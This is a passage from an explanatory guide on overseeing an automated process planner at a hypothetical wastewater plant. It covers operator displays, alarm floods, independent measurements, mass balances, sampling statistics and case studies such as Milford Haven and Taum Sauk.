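| Distance from limits | Ammonia 0.9 mg/L below the level at which fallback control takes over; oxygen set point 0.2 mg/L above its lowest permitted value |
| Confidence | Ammonia 2.8 mg/L at 03:00 (range 2.7–2.9) and 3.0 at 05:00 (range 2.7–3.3); 36 of the last 40 measurements fell within the predicted range |

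The entries are most useful together. At its present rate, ammonia would trigger fallback control nine plans from now, at 04:15. But the planner predicts only 3.0 mg/L by 05:00, so the rise must slow down in its model. If the operator sees that ammonia has already reached 3.0 mg/L by 03:00, she knows the prediction was wrong and has 75 minutes before fallback control takes over.

Knowing the planner's goal helps the operator understand actions that look odd. Raising the oxygen at 05:00, while ammonia is still at an acceptable level, seems wasteful unless she knows that the morning load is coming. The confidence entry needs the most care because the planner calculates the range from its own model, so the screen also shows the record of earlier predictions, which she can compare with the trend.

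The screen should also make clear who needs to act. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. Participants often tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. One of their main requests for an oversight screen was a clear understanding of their own role and tasks. Grading is very different from process control, and people's preferences don't show which display would help them find more errors. Still, an entry such as "No action needed from you before 05:00" takes up little space.

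### How a planner hides a failing blower

A screen that shows only whether the plant is meeting its targets can look normal for weeks while a machine is failing. Suppose the example plant has two blowers, A and B, and each can deliver 4,000 m³ of air an hour. During the morning peak, the plant needs 6,000 m³ an hour to hold the oxygen at 2.0 mg/L. Blower A is wearing out and loses 400 m³ an hour of capacity every week. The planner always runs both blowers at the same percentage of full speed, and each blower's output is proportional to its speed.

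| Week | Blower A's maximum (m³/h) | Both blowers' maximum (m³/h) | Speed at the morning peak | Oxygen reading (mg/L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 75% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3,200 | 7,200 | 83% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 2,400 | 6,400 | 94% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 100% | 2.0 |
| 6 | 1,600 | 5,600 | 100% | 1.5 |
| 7 | 1,200 | 5,200 | 100% | Below 1.5 |

For five weeks the oxygen reading doesn't change. In week 6 the blowers can no longer hold 2.0 mg/L, so the planner lowers the set point to 1.5 mg/L for the peak, which cuts the air needed to 5,600 m³ an hour. The plant is still within its operating envelope, and the reading still matches the set point. The first oxygen alarm comes in week 7, when the planner has nothing left to adjust.

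With an ordinary controller, the wear would have stayed hidden until week 5, as Bainbridge's argument predicts. With the planner, it stays hidden for longer because the planner can also change the target, and does so often enough that a target of 1.5 mg/L looks like another routine saving. Meanwhile, the plant has lost much of its reserve. If blower B had tripped during the peak, blower A could have supplied two-thirds of the air needed in week 0 but only 29% in week 6.

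The operator could see the fault earlier if the screen compared each blower's airflow with that of a healthy blower at the same speed. In week 2, blower A runs at 83% speed and should deliver about 3,330 m³ an hour, but it delivers 2,670, or 80% of that. A warning set at 85% of the expected airflow would come five weeks before the oxygen alarm. The comparison needs an airflow meter on each blower, because a single meter on the shared pipe would still show 6,000 m³ an hour.

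Automation can also be hidden from operators by design, as it was in the Boeing 737 MAX. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) describes software that pushed the aircraft's nose down, without alerting the pilots, when a sensor indicated that it was climbing too steeply. Boeing assumed the software would work reliably in the background and left it out of the flight crew's manual. In two fatal accidents, a faulty sensor triggered the software, and the pilots struggled against a system they didn't know about.

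Skraaning and colleagues accept that some automation can stay hidden. Electronic stability control in cars corrects skids silently and saves thousands of lives a year, and they see little reason for it to show the driver what it is doing. They leave open how to tell in advance which other functions can safely stay hidden. One reasonable test is whether a person might ever have to take over the function or repair a fault it is compensating for. By that test, the automatic control of the blowers should clearly be visible to operators.

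### Displays built on mass and energy balances

Comparing a blower's airflow with its speed is a small example of ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen set out in a 1992 paper. A conventional display shows each sensor's reading as a separate number or bar, so operators have to remember how the readings relate. Vicente and Rasmussen proposed showing those relations on the display. They were mainly concerned with faults that no designer had foreseen, for which there is no alarm or procedure. Such a fault should still disturb a balance somewhere, because water and heat can't appear from nowhere.

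The designer first describes the plant at five levels, from its purpose to its parts. At the invented plant, they would be:

- Purpose: clean water within the permit, at an acceptable cost.
- Balances: water entering a tank, minus water leaving it, equals the change in what it holds. Oxygen and energy have similar balances.
- Processes: aeration, settling, storage and pumping.
- Equipment: the speed of each blower and the position of each valve.
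- Physical form: where each machine is and what it looks like.

Moving down the list shows how the plant achieves something, and moving up shows why a part matters. Conventional screens mostly cover the equipment.

Suppose the storm tank's return pumps are running, their meter reads 300 m³ an hour, and nothing should be flowing in. The tank should lose 75 m³ in 15 minutes, but the level sensor shows a loss of 45 m³. Either reading looks normal by itself. A display that plots the water balance would show the 30 m³ discrepancy, but the operator would still have to find out whether the meter is wrong, the level sensor is wrong, or water is getting in.

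Vicente and his colleagues tested the idea on DURESS, short for Dual Reservoir System Simulation. Two pumps feed two reservoirs through a network of valves, and each reservoir has a heater and an outlet. The participant has to supply a set flow of water from each reservoir at a set temperature. Each reservoir follows two equations:

- Change in volume = inflow − outflow
- Change in stored energy = energy in the inflow + heat from the heater − energy in the outflow

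One interface showed only the equipment settings and the goal variables, while the second also drew the balances. For volume, the second interface showed inflow on a scale above the reservoir and outflow on a scale below, with a line joining them. The line was vertical when the level was steady, and its slope showed the direction and speed of any change.

Klaus Christoffersen, Christopher Hunter and Vicente published the longest study in papers from 1996 to 1998. Six people ran the simulator almost every weekday for six months, three with each interface. On routine start-ups, the two groups had similar average times, but the group without the balances was less consistent and occasionally took much longer, even after months of practice. When the researchers introduced faults, the group with the balances generally detected them sooner and diagnosed them more accurately. A study of about a month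 by William Pawlak and Vicente had also found little difference in normal running and an advantage for the interface with the balances when something broke.

Participants could learn to line up the display's graphics without thinking about the water and heat they represented, and those who did understood the process poorly. With three people in each group, individual differences like this could easily affect the averages.

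Balances also depend on good measurements. In 2004 Dal Vernon Reising and Penelope Sanderson reported an experiment with a simulated pasteuriser in which an ecological display helped people diagnose failures when it had a full set of sensors. When the display had only a minimal set and had to calculate some values from others, it lost much of that advantage. At the invented plant, if the software inferred airflow from blower speed, the airflow would look perfect even when the blower was badly worn.

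The DURESS results are a good reason to draw the balances on a wastewater plant's screen. But the participants controlled the process by hand, so the results don't show that an operator will understand how a planner is affecting those balances.

### Making automation visible to nuclear crews

The best evidence on showing operators the automation itself comes from *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019), which reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. In this work, "transparency" means that operators can directly see what the automation is responsible for, what it is doing and what effect it has.

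In the first two experiments, the automation consisted of interlocks, controllers, protections and automatic programs for individual parts of the plant. Crews with the transparent display saw the automatic activity next to the pump or valve it affected, along with detailed displays of the controllers and programs. The second experiment added spoken messages. In the third, a software agent carried out a procedure to start the plant from cold, while the crews monitored it and intervened when it was interrupted. The transparent version had two extra displays that listed the agent's past, present and upcoming actions and any alerts. Without them, crews had to work out what was happening from the plant's measurements.

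A review of 17 experiments by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, gives the results of greater transparency in each case:

| Measure | Component automation (first two experiments) | Start-up agent (third experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| Workload, as crews rated it | Lower | No change |
| Situation awareness | No change in the first, better in the second | No change |
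| Response to upsets | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Deviations detected | More | Fewer |
| Goals achieved | More | No change |

In the second experiment, the crew's awareness improved when the spoken messages told them both what had failed and why. Messages that gave only the failure didn't have the same effect. At the invented plant, "Blower A stopped, motor overheated" would be better than "Blower A stopped".

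The third experiment is more worrying for a plant with a planner, because a planner resembles the start-up agent more than it resembles a single controller. Crews with the extra displays noticed fewer process deviations and checked the plant's information less often. They may have watched the agent instead of the reactor. Skraaning and colleagues later cited a 2009 experiment from this work as showing that visible automation can overload operators and distract them from their core tasks. If they meant the start-up experiment, distraction fits the results better than overload, since the crews reported no extra workload.

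However, the third experiment used a different kind of automation and also showed the information about it on separate screens instead of beside the equipment, so we can't tell which change removed the benefit. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution in extending the principle to agents, while van de Merwe and colleagues suggest considering whether to build the information into existing displays. The invented plant could follow both pieces of advice by marking the planner's next oxygen set point on the trend line the operator already watches. Nobody has shown that this would work for a planner, but it would at least let her keep watching the tank's readings.

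The wider evidence mildly favours transparency. In the review, it tended to help when people had to judge an agent's proposals or supervise its work. In some experiments, people accepted more correct proposals and rejected more incorrect ones. Most experiments found no increase in workload, though in one people looked at the display for longer, and in another extra text made the task feel more demanding.

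Twelve of the 17 experiments used people who weren't experts in the job, and about half involved military tasks such as directing drones. Many followed a framework with three levels of information: what the agent is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed tests of that framework and found the evidence too inconsistent to validate it. Designers had put the same kind of information at different levels, and effects on situation awareness were small or absent. The five entries on the invented plant's screen give similar information, so the plant would have to test them with its own operators.

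### AI advice in a simulated chemical control room

A group of researchers in Ireland, Italy and elsewhere has studied AI advice during process faults. Their simulator represents a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air, with 80 possible alarms. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, describe an experiment with 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering. Each had an hour of training and an hour of scenarios, under one of four conditions:

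- alarms in no order of importance, with procedures on paper
- alarms ranked by priority, with procedures on paper
- ranked alarms, with procedures on the screen
- the same screen, with AI advice

The scenarios became steadily harder. In the first, the automatic pressure control of the methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In the next, the nitrogen supply failed, and the participant had to switch to a slow backup. In the last, a temperature controller failed and nobody could fix it from the control room, so the participant had to call a supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating.

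The AI combined two methods. A probabilistic model, based largely on the physical equations of the process, checked for faults, made predictions up to ten minutes ahead and recommended a range for each setting. A reinforcement-learning agent then picked an exact value, which the system used only if it fell within that range. In the first scenario, the model recommended a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 m³ an hour and the agent chose 5.6.

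Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, compared 25 people who had the advice with 23 who didn't. The average times, in seconds, cover 21 people from each group:

| Scenario | First action, without advice | First action, with advice | Main correction, without advice | Main correction, with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control fails | 276 | 107 | 339 | 259 |
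| Nitrogen supply fails | 267 | 63 | 361 | 155 |
| Temperature control fails | 190 | 117 | 788 | 680 |

The advice clearly led to an earlier first action in the first two scenarios and an earlier main correction in the second. The other differences, including both in the hardest scenario, were too uncertain to rely on.

The advice had a smaller effect on workload than Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest in their abstract, which says it can reduce cognitive workload. Participants rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on mental demand, time pressure, effort and similar factors. Overall scores didn't differ with and without the advice, and only frustration was lower with it. Average heart rate was also lower with the advice, but the difference was borderline.

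The groups rated their own situation awareness about equally after each scenario, but participants with the advice scored lower overall when an observer questioned them during the scenario. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that these participants relied too much on the system, and that following a full procedure takes longer but teaches people more about the situation.

That explanation is plausible, but differences in the questions and their timing may account for part of the gap. Amazu and colleagues asked people with AI advice about the AI's suggestion, while others had to explain which alarm came first and why it had gone off. The AI group also got its first question as early as the second minute, while most others got theirs around the sixth, so the AI group could be expected to know less about the fault.

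A related paper, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, doesn't settle the matter. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) report greater situation awareness among 47 participants in the abstract, but warn in the introduction that the advice could reduce it. The three papers share researchers, a simulator and apparently many of the same participants, so they count as roughly one experiment. None of the scenarios tested whether people would reject harmful advice, which matters most for oversight.

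How the participants responded to the advice may be more useful to a designer than the scores. Several didn't notice a suggestion at first. Many preferred the procedures on the screen and turned to the AI only when time was short. When participants tried to follow both, the two sometimes seemed to conflict, and they then stopped using the AI. The same could happen at the invented plant if the planner recommended an oxygen set point of 1.6 mg/L while the written night procedure still specified 2.0.

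Amazu and colleagues recommend delaying the AI's suggestion so that operators rely on their own judgement first and ask for help if they need it. They didn't test this arrangement, and it would lose some of the speed that was the clearest benefit of the advice. Whether to delay the suggestion could depend on the time budget. An operator with three hours before a breach can form her own view first, but one with ten minutes probably can't.

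Plain layout mattered too. One participant pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue. In the last scenario, the supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm alone, but none did, because too many other alarms were going off.

### The alarm flood at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, a lightning storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. About five hours later, roughly 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. Twenty-six people had minor injuries. Fewer people than usual were on site because it was a Sunday.

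In *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, found that a control valve was shut when the control system indicated that it was open. Liquid kept flowing into a distillation column but couldn't leave through that valve, so the column filled. The excess went to the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas. There it overfilled a drum designed to catch liquid and broke a corroded pipe beyond it.

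The operators tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Their displays made the real problem hard to see. HSE found that the control graphics gave no overview of the process and that too many alarms made their response less effective. In the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.3 seconds. If each alarm took ten seconds to read and acknowledge, they could have dealt with only about 128, even if they did nothing else.

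A mass balance might have exposed the fault hours earlier, because liquid was entering the column and not coming out, whatever the valve's indicator showed. HSE's full report recommended overview displays that summarise mass and volume balances where appropriate, the same remedy that DURESS's designers reached.

IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, draws the lesson that a site should have no more alarms than the control-board operator can effectively monitor. Two industry documents put numbers on this. EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association, first appeared in 1999, and the International Society of Automation followed with its standard ISA-18.2 in 2009. Their main targets for one operator are:

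| Situation | Target or warning level |
|---|---|
| Normal running, very likely acceptable | About one alarm every 10 minutes, or 150 a day |
| Normal running, most an operator can manage | About two every 10 minutes, or 300 a day |
| Alarm flood | More than 10 in 10 minutes |
| Time spent in floods | Less than about 1% |

These figures come more from industrial experience than from controlled experiments, and a rate that is safe for simple alarms may be too high for ones that are hard to interpret. Even so, the 275 alarms at Milford Haven came at about 25 times the rate at which an alarm flood begins.

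### When the planner adds its own alerts

Planners can easily make an alarm flood worse, because much of what they calculate could become an alert. Suppose the invented plant normally has 140 alarms a day, just within the target. The planner's supplier then adds a message whenever a limit alters a plan or a measurement falls outside its predicted range. This happens with half of the plans, which adds 48 messages a day and brings the operator's total to 188. She learns to clear the planner's messages without reading them, even though one of them may be the only sign of a worn blower.

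The effect is worse in an emergency. If a blower trips, the plant itself might raise seven alarms in ten minutes, for the motor, the air pressure, the airflow and the oxygen in each of four tanks. The planner then adds eight more, one for each of the four oxygen readings outside its prediction and one each for maximum blower speed, low confidence, having no permitted plan and switching to fallback control. The blower trip has then caused 15 alarms in ten minutes, which is a flood.

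ISA-18.2 reserves the word "alarm" for a condition that needs a timely response from the operator. Most of the planner's messages don't meet this definition and belong in the status information on screen or in a log for the engineers. The rest can be combined into one alarm that states what happened, what the automation did and what the operator still needs to do: "Blower A stopped. Planner can't hold oxygen above 1.5 mg/L. Fallback control is on. Start the standby blower."

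Grouping alerts is risky because software that suppresses the expected consequences of one fault may also suppress signs of another. If the ammonia analyser fails while the blower is down, a rule that silences all planner alerts for 20 minutes will also hide the analyser failure. The plant should therefore list which messages a blower trip can silence, and leave the analyser's fault alarm off the list.

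## Checking results with measurements the planner does not control

Most of the readings on the operator's screen come from instruments that the planner also uses, so a faulty analyser gives both the operator and the planner the same wrong reading. The environmental scientist at the invented wastewater plant therefore needs independent measurements, meaning ones that the planner does not use as its target and can influence only by changing the real process. A laboratory test of the discharge qualifies, but a second ammonia analyser does not if the planner averages its readings with those of the first.

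### Choosing what to measure

The scientist first lists the outcomes that matter for the river, the air and the permit, including any that nobody measures yet. He then marks the ones the planner measures and looks for an independent measurement of every outcome on the list.

| Outcome | Does the planner measure it? | Independent measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Ammonia in the discharge | Yes | Laboratory test on randomly chosen days |
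| Phosphorus in the discharge | Partly; its analyser detects only dissolved phosphate | Laboratory test for total phosphorus, and a monthly balance |
| Sewage overflowing from the storm tank | Only through the tank level | A flow meter on the overflow pipe |
| Nitrous oxide from the aeration tanks | No | A dissolved-gas sensor that the planner can't read |
| Oxygen in the river | No | Loggers above and below the outfall |
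| Insects and worms on the riverbed | No | Surveys above and below the outfall in spring and autumn |

Cost limits which independent measurements are practical. *Cost of Sensing in Optimal Control* (2026) notes that ammonia and nitrate sensors are expensive and need regular maintenance, and proposes a treatment-plant controller that uses its sensors for as little time as possible while keeping the process near its normal operating point. This approach may suit the planner's own instruments but not the scientist's, because a planner that decides when to measure can influence the record without changing the process.

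Missing data is common. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic, 2026) used two years of records from Avedøre, a full-scale Danish plant, and 43% of the values were missing. The scientist should record a missing result as missing, not as a pass.

### How a good reading can hide a bad result

Suppose the planner saves electricity by cutting the air supply until the ammonia analyser reads 2.0 mg/L. The analyser then drifts, reading a further 0.05 mg/L too low each week. The table compares the plant after 20 weeks with the same plant under a fixed air supply.

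| Control | Analyser reading | True ammonia |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed air supply | 1.0 mg/L | 2.0 mg/L |
| Planner | 2.0 mg/L | 3.0 mg/L |

With a fixed air supply, the reading falls by half, and somebody will probably ask why. The planner keeps the reading on target by supplying less air, which looks like a saving, while the river receives an extra 10 kg of ammonia a day. If the analyser had drifted upwards instead, the planner would have used more air, and the extra cost would have appeared on the electricity bill.

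A badly placed sensor can mislead the planner even when it is accurate. For example, an aeration tank might have an air valve at each end and an oxygen probe near the first valve. Supplying 500 m³ of air an hour through each valve keeps oxygen at 2.0 mg/L throughout the tank. To save air, the planner cuts the second valve to 300 m³ an hour, which doesn't change the probe's reading. Total air use falls by 20%, but oxygen at the far end drops to 0.8 mg/L. A hand sample taken beside the probe would match its reading, so the scientist has to sample the far end instead. An ordinary optimiser with one probe can fail this way, and more advanced planners might make measurements misleading in less obvious ways.

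### The Taum Sauk reservoir

The Taum Sauk hydroelectric plant in Missouri pumped water to a hilltop reservoir, mostly at night, and later released it through turbines. A program stopped the pumps when sensors indicated that the reservoir was full. Before dawn on 14 December 2005, the pumps overfilled it. Water poured over the wall, eroded the rock embankment beneath and opened a gap more than 650 feet wide. The reservoir emptied within about 25 minutes. According to ENR's *Independent panel named to investigate Missouri reservoir failure*, the flood knocked a house off its foundation and injured three children.

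The program followed fixed rules and did not optimise anything. Its failure is still relevant because a planner using the same sensors would have had the same false information.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses US hydroelectric projects, appointed three engineers to find the technical cause. Hendron, Ehasz and Paul (2006), in *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach*, traced it to sensors installed in 2004, when the owner, AmerenUE, lined the reservoir to reduce leaks. The sensors sat deep in the water and measured its pressure, which was used to calculate the water level. AmerenUE didn't bolt the sensors' protective pipes to the concrete because the bolts would have pierced the liner. The pipes came loose and bowed sideways, which lifted the sensors. With less water above them, the sensors gave readings that were too low.

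| On the final morning | Elevation (feet) |
|---|---|
| Level at which the program would have stopped the last pump | 1,594.0 |
| Reading when an operator stopped it by hand | 1,593.7 |
| Lowest point on top of the wall | 1,597.0 |
| Probable true water level | About 1,597.7 |

The operator, working from a control centre elsewhere, stopped the pump slightly earlier than the program would have. Human control made no difference, because the operator and the program relied on the same reading.

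Two backup probes were meant to stop the pumps when water touched them, but they were higher than the lowest part of the wall. FERC's staff report, *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006), describes how changes to the program had weakened them further. At first, either probe could stop the pumps. After several false trips, which staff blamed on waves, the program required both probes to stay wet for a minute. FERC estimates that the water reached the lower probe but not the upper one. It found no record of the technical reasons for the changes, and AmerenUE had no formal process for controlling or testing them.

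Staff had three other ways to discover that the readings were wrong.

- They could look. On 27 September, with the controls showing 1,596 feet, two employees climbed onto a vehicle and saw water within four inches of the top of the wall. Hendron and colleagues describe visual checks as otherwise "almost non-existent".
- A pressure gauge in the pipe down to the power station gave a second estimate when the pumps and turbines were off. On 13 December it read 4.2 feet higher than the reservoir sensors.
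- They could compare the pumping with the rise in level. Two pumps normally raised the water by a foot in eight minutes or less. On the night of 13 December, the reading rose about one foot in 20 minutes, when it should have risen 2.5 to 3 feet. Two days earlier, it had risen only 0.17 feet in 20 minutes.

The system recorded these rates but had no alarm for them. FERC thinks an alarm might have led an operator to investigate. The pressure gauge was harder to use. FERC found that the difference between its readings and those of the reservoir sensors grew from April to August and shrank again by December, following the water temperature. A four-foot gap was therefore a clear warning only to someone who knew that the two had agreed closely the previous winter. The scientist at the invented plant should likewise start comparing his instruments with the planner's before anything goes wrong, and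 continue for at least a year.

AmerenUE responded by adding 0.4 feet to the readings in September and, after finding the loose pipes in October, lowering the levels at which the pumps stopped by two feet. A fixed correction works only if the error stays the same size, and this error kept growing. Staff of the Missouri Public Service Commission, quoted by Water Power Magazine, called the breach "entirely avoidable" because the company had known for over two months that the sensors were unreliable and hadn't repaired them.

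### A phosphorus balance

Comparing the pumping with the rise in level is a simple mass balance. Phosphorus suits the same method because, unlike nitrogen, it doesn't leave a treatment plant as a gas. Almost all the phosphorus that enters must leave in the water or in the sludge, the settled solids that the plant removes.

The hypothetical plant receives 10,000 m³ of sewage a day containing 6 mg/L of phosphorus, or 60 kg in total. According to the planner's analyser, the discharge contains 0.5 mg/L and so carries away 5 kg. The sludge should therefore contain 55 kg, but laboratory tests find only 48 kg.

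Unexplained phosphorus = 60 − 5 − 48 = 7 kg a day

If all of the missing phosphorus were reaching the river, its true concentration in the discharge would be 1.2 mg/L, more than twice the reading. This could happen if particles of iron and phosphorus failed to settle, because an analyser that detects only dissolved phosphate would miss them.

Before raising the alarm, the scientist has to ask whether measurement error could explain the gap. He estimates a typical error, meaning one standard deviation, for each quantity:

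| Quantity | Amount (kg a day) | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Inflow | 60 | 5%, or 3.0 kg |
| Discharge | 5 | 10%, or 0.5 kg |
| Sludge | 48 | 8%, or 3.8 kg |

If the errors are unrelated, they combine through their squares:

Error in the balance = √(3.0² + 0.5² + 3.8²) = 4.9 kg

The gap is only 1.4 times this error. If the errors are normally distributed, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 7 kg, in either direction, on about 15% of days. The amount of phosphorus in the tanks can also change from day to day. A single day's balance is therefore weak evidence.

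Suppose the gap still averages 7 kg after 30 days, and the scientist has allowed for any change in the amount of sludge in the tanks. Errors that vary randomly from day to day largely cancel out, but constant errors, such as those from a flow meter that always reads high, don't. If constant errors contribute 3.0 kg to the daily error of 4.9 kg, the varying part is √(4.9² − 3.0²) = 3.9 kg. Averaging over 30 days reduces that part to 3.9 ÷ √30 = 0.7 kg. The error in the monthly average is therefore √(3.0² + 0.7²) = 3.1 kg, and the gap is about 2.3 times as large. Errors of this size would produce a gap that large about 2% of the time.

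The gap in the phosphorus balance is enough to justify an investigation, but not to blame the planner. The scientist should first test the discharge for total phosphorus, because the test is cheap and the missing phosphorus would do the most harm in the river. If the result is normal, he can check the flow meter and how staff sample the sludge. The figures can be wrong even when the balance shows no gap, because an error in the sludge figure can cancel one in the discharge figure.

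### How many samples does it take to find a breach?

Suppose the discharge breaches a limit on 5% of days, or about 18 days a year. A sample from a randomly chosen day has a 95% chance of missing every breach. The chance that n independent samples all miss is 0.95ⁿ, so a 95% chance of catching at least one requires:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 = 58.4

The scientist needs 59 samples, which would take more than 13 months to collect at one a week. At the same level of confidence, even if all 52 weekly samples in a year pass, the plant could be in breach on up to 5.6% of days, or about 20 days a year. If breaches occur on only 1% of days, he needs 299 samples, or nearly six years of weekly sampling.

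These figures assume that one day's result reveals nothing about the next. In practice, results show autocorrelation, meaning that neighbouring days tend to be alike. A cold spell or a fouled probe can cause a whole run of breaches. Suppose 5% of days are still in breach, but in runs that last six days on average. A run then starts after about 0.88% of clean days, and the chance that n consecutive daily samples all miss is:

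0.95 × (1 − 0.0088)ⁿ⁻¹

With 59 consecutive days of sampling, the chance of seeing a breach falls from 95% to 43%, because the whole period may fall between two runs. Raising it back to 95% would take 336 consecutive days. Weekly results depend less on each other, so about 80 would be enough. If the laboratory can afford only 59 tests, the scientist should spread them over the year instead of using them all in two months.

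Predictable sampling times can be a worse problem than autocorrelation. If phosphorus is back to normal by Monday night, a scientist who samples only on Tuesdays will never detect the weekend cuts in the iron dose, however many samples he takes. Staff can also make samples unrepresentative without meaning to, for example by cleaning the tanks on the morning of a sample. The scientist should pick the dates with a random number generator and keep them out of any data the planner receives.

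A sampler that mixes small hourly samples gives a good daily average but can hide a short peak. If ammonia is at 1 mg/L for 22 hours and 12 mg/L for two, the mixed sample contains 1.9 mg/L, even though two hours at 12 mg/L might harm fish.

Random samples show how often breaches occur. To find a suspected problem quickly, the scientist should also sample when the planner is most likely to cause it, such as on dry Sundays or cold nights. The scientist has to keep these results separate from the random samples, because combining them would exaggerate how often the plant is in breach.

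### Nitrous oxide

Treatment plants have adopted lower oxygen levels to reduce operating costs, according to *Understanding Nitrous Oxide (N2O) Impacts on Carbon Footprint* (2024). A planner that minimises electricity use will tend to lower oxygen levels too. Nitrous oxide may then rise without affecting anything the planner measures.

Some bacteria produce nitrous oxide as a by-product when they oxidise ammonia. Others make it as an intermediate when they turn nitrate into harmless nitrogen gas, and it escapes if that process stops halfway. *Microbes and Climate Change* reports that emissions peak where oxygen is running low. But the gas can form with high, low or no oxygen, according to *Pursuing Low Cost Operational Changes to Mitigate Nitrous Oxide*, so the effect of cutting the air supply is hard to predict.

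Duan, van den Akker and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating nitrous oxide emissions at a full-scale wastewater treatment plant*, lowered the oxygen to reduce emissions of the gas, and the measured results were more encouraging than theory might suggest. The share of nitrogen that escaped as nitrous oxide fell from 0.89% to 0.58%, a cut of about 35%, and aeration used 20% less energy. Long-term monitoring found no effect on nutrient removal. They chose the strategy using a model of how the gas forms and then measured the outcome, which a planner pursuing only electricity savings would not do.

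*Emissions, Energy, and Performance* (Gutenberger, Downing and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of two full-scale basins run side by side at Green Bay, Wisconsin. The researchers held one at 3 mg/L of oxygen. They lowered the other in steps to 0.3 mg/L over seven months, then varied its oxygen for another four months. At low oxygen, the test basin needed 22–30% less air for the same load. Nitrous oxide rose when oxygen first dropped to 0.5 mg/L, then returned to about its earlier level as the process adapted.

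The Green Bay result for nitrous oxide is weaker than the one for air. The study describes gas sensors only in the test basin, so the second basin can't show what would have happened without the change. A probe failed in August, and the team had not yet taken measurements over a winter. Some of the researchers worked for EnviroMix, which developed the control strategy.

Aboobakar (2014), in *Quantification of greenhouse gas emissions in biological wastewater treatment*, found low nitrous oxide emissions, 0.05–0.2% of nitrogen, at an oxygen set point of 1.5 mg/L. But where nitrate conversion was incomplete, particularly with intermittent aeration, 2.4% and 4.1% of the nitrogen removed became nitrous oxide. These percentages have different bases and aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the way a planner reduces aeration may matter as much as the size of the reduction. Aboobakar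 concluded that only long-term continuous monitoring could reveal how much emissions vary, so a few spot measurements would not be enough at the invented plant.

A small increase in nitrous oxide emissions would cancel the climate benefit of using less electricity. Suppose 400 kg of nitrogen enters the invented plant each day, and the planner saves 600 kWh of electricity a day. If generating each kilowatt-hour emits 0.3 kg of carbon dioxide, this avoids 180 kg a day. Nitrous oxide warms the climate about 273 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide over a century, so an extra 180 ÷ 273 = 0.66 kg of it would cancel the saving. That amount contains 0.42 kg of nitrogen, or about 0.1% of what enters the plant. The benefit would therefore disappear if the share of nitrogen escaping as nitrous oxide rose from 0.5% to about 0.6%. With cleaner electricity, a smaller rise would be enough.

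None of this shows that a planner will increase emissions. The plant needs a sensor in place before the planner starts cutting the air, and the sensor should keep measuring through at least one winter.

### Switching the planner on and off

If nitrous oxide or ammonia rises, the scientist still has to find out whether the planner caused it. The easiest way is to compare results before and after installation, which is how most savings are reported. For example, energy use at San Pedro del Pinatar in Spain fell 41%, from about 1.03 to 0.61 kWh per cubic metre, over three phases of improvements, according to *Methodology for Energy Optimization in Wastewater Treatment Plants. Phase III*. That is a large fall, but other changes may have contributed to it, as with Google's before-and-after figure.

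Switching the planner on and off for alternating periods, as in Luo and colleagues' cooling trials, gives better evidence. Switching daily would be too fast for a wastewater plant, because the effects of one period on its bacteria last into the next. At Green Bay, where solids stayed in the process for 7 to 32 days on average, ending a trial during the initial rise in nitrous oxide would have led to the wrong conclusion about the long-term effect.

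The hypothetical plant could use six-week periods and ignore the first three weeks of each. In a well-mixed process where solids stay ten days on average, about 12% of the solids present at the start of a period remain after three weeks. If solids stay 30 days on average, about half remain, so the periods have to be longer.

Season is the other difficulty, since cold water slows the bacteria. The plant can deal with this by pairing neighbouring periods and tossing a coin to decide which comes first. One year's results for ammonia might be:

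| Pair | Planner off (mg/L) | Planner on (mg/L) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 2.8 | 3.3 | +0.5 |
| Spring | 2.0 | 2.2 | +0.2 |
| Summer | 1.2 | 1.3 | +0.1 |
| Autumn | 1.7 | 2.1 | +0.4 |

The planner raised ammonia by 0.3 mg/L on average, and by more in the cold. If the plant had run without the planner in winter and with it in summer, ammonia would have fallen from 2.8 to 1.3 mg/L, and the planner would have appeared to halve it. With only four pairs, however, all the differences would have the same sign one time in eight even if the planner had no effect, so the scientist should continue into a second year.

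A plant with two similar treatment lines can run the planner on one and not the other, as at Green Bay. Both lines then have the same weather and sewage, and neither has to switch the planner on and off. Staff should swap which line uses the planner at least once, in case one line has better diffusers.

### Harm that appears months later

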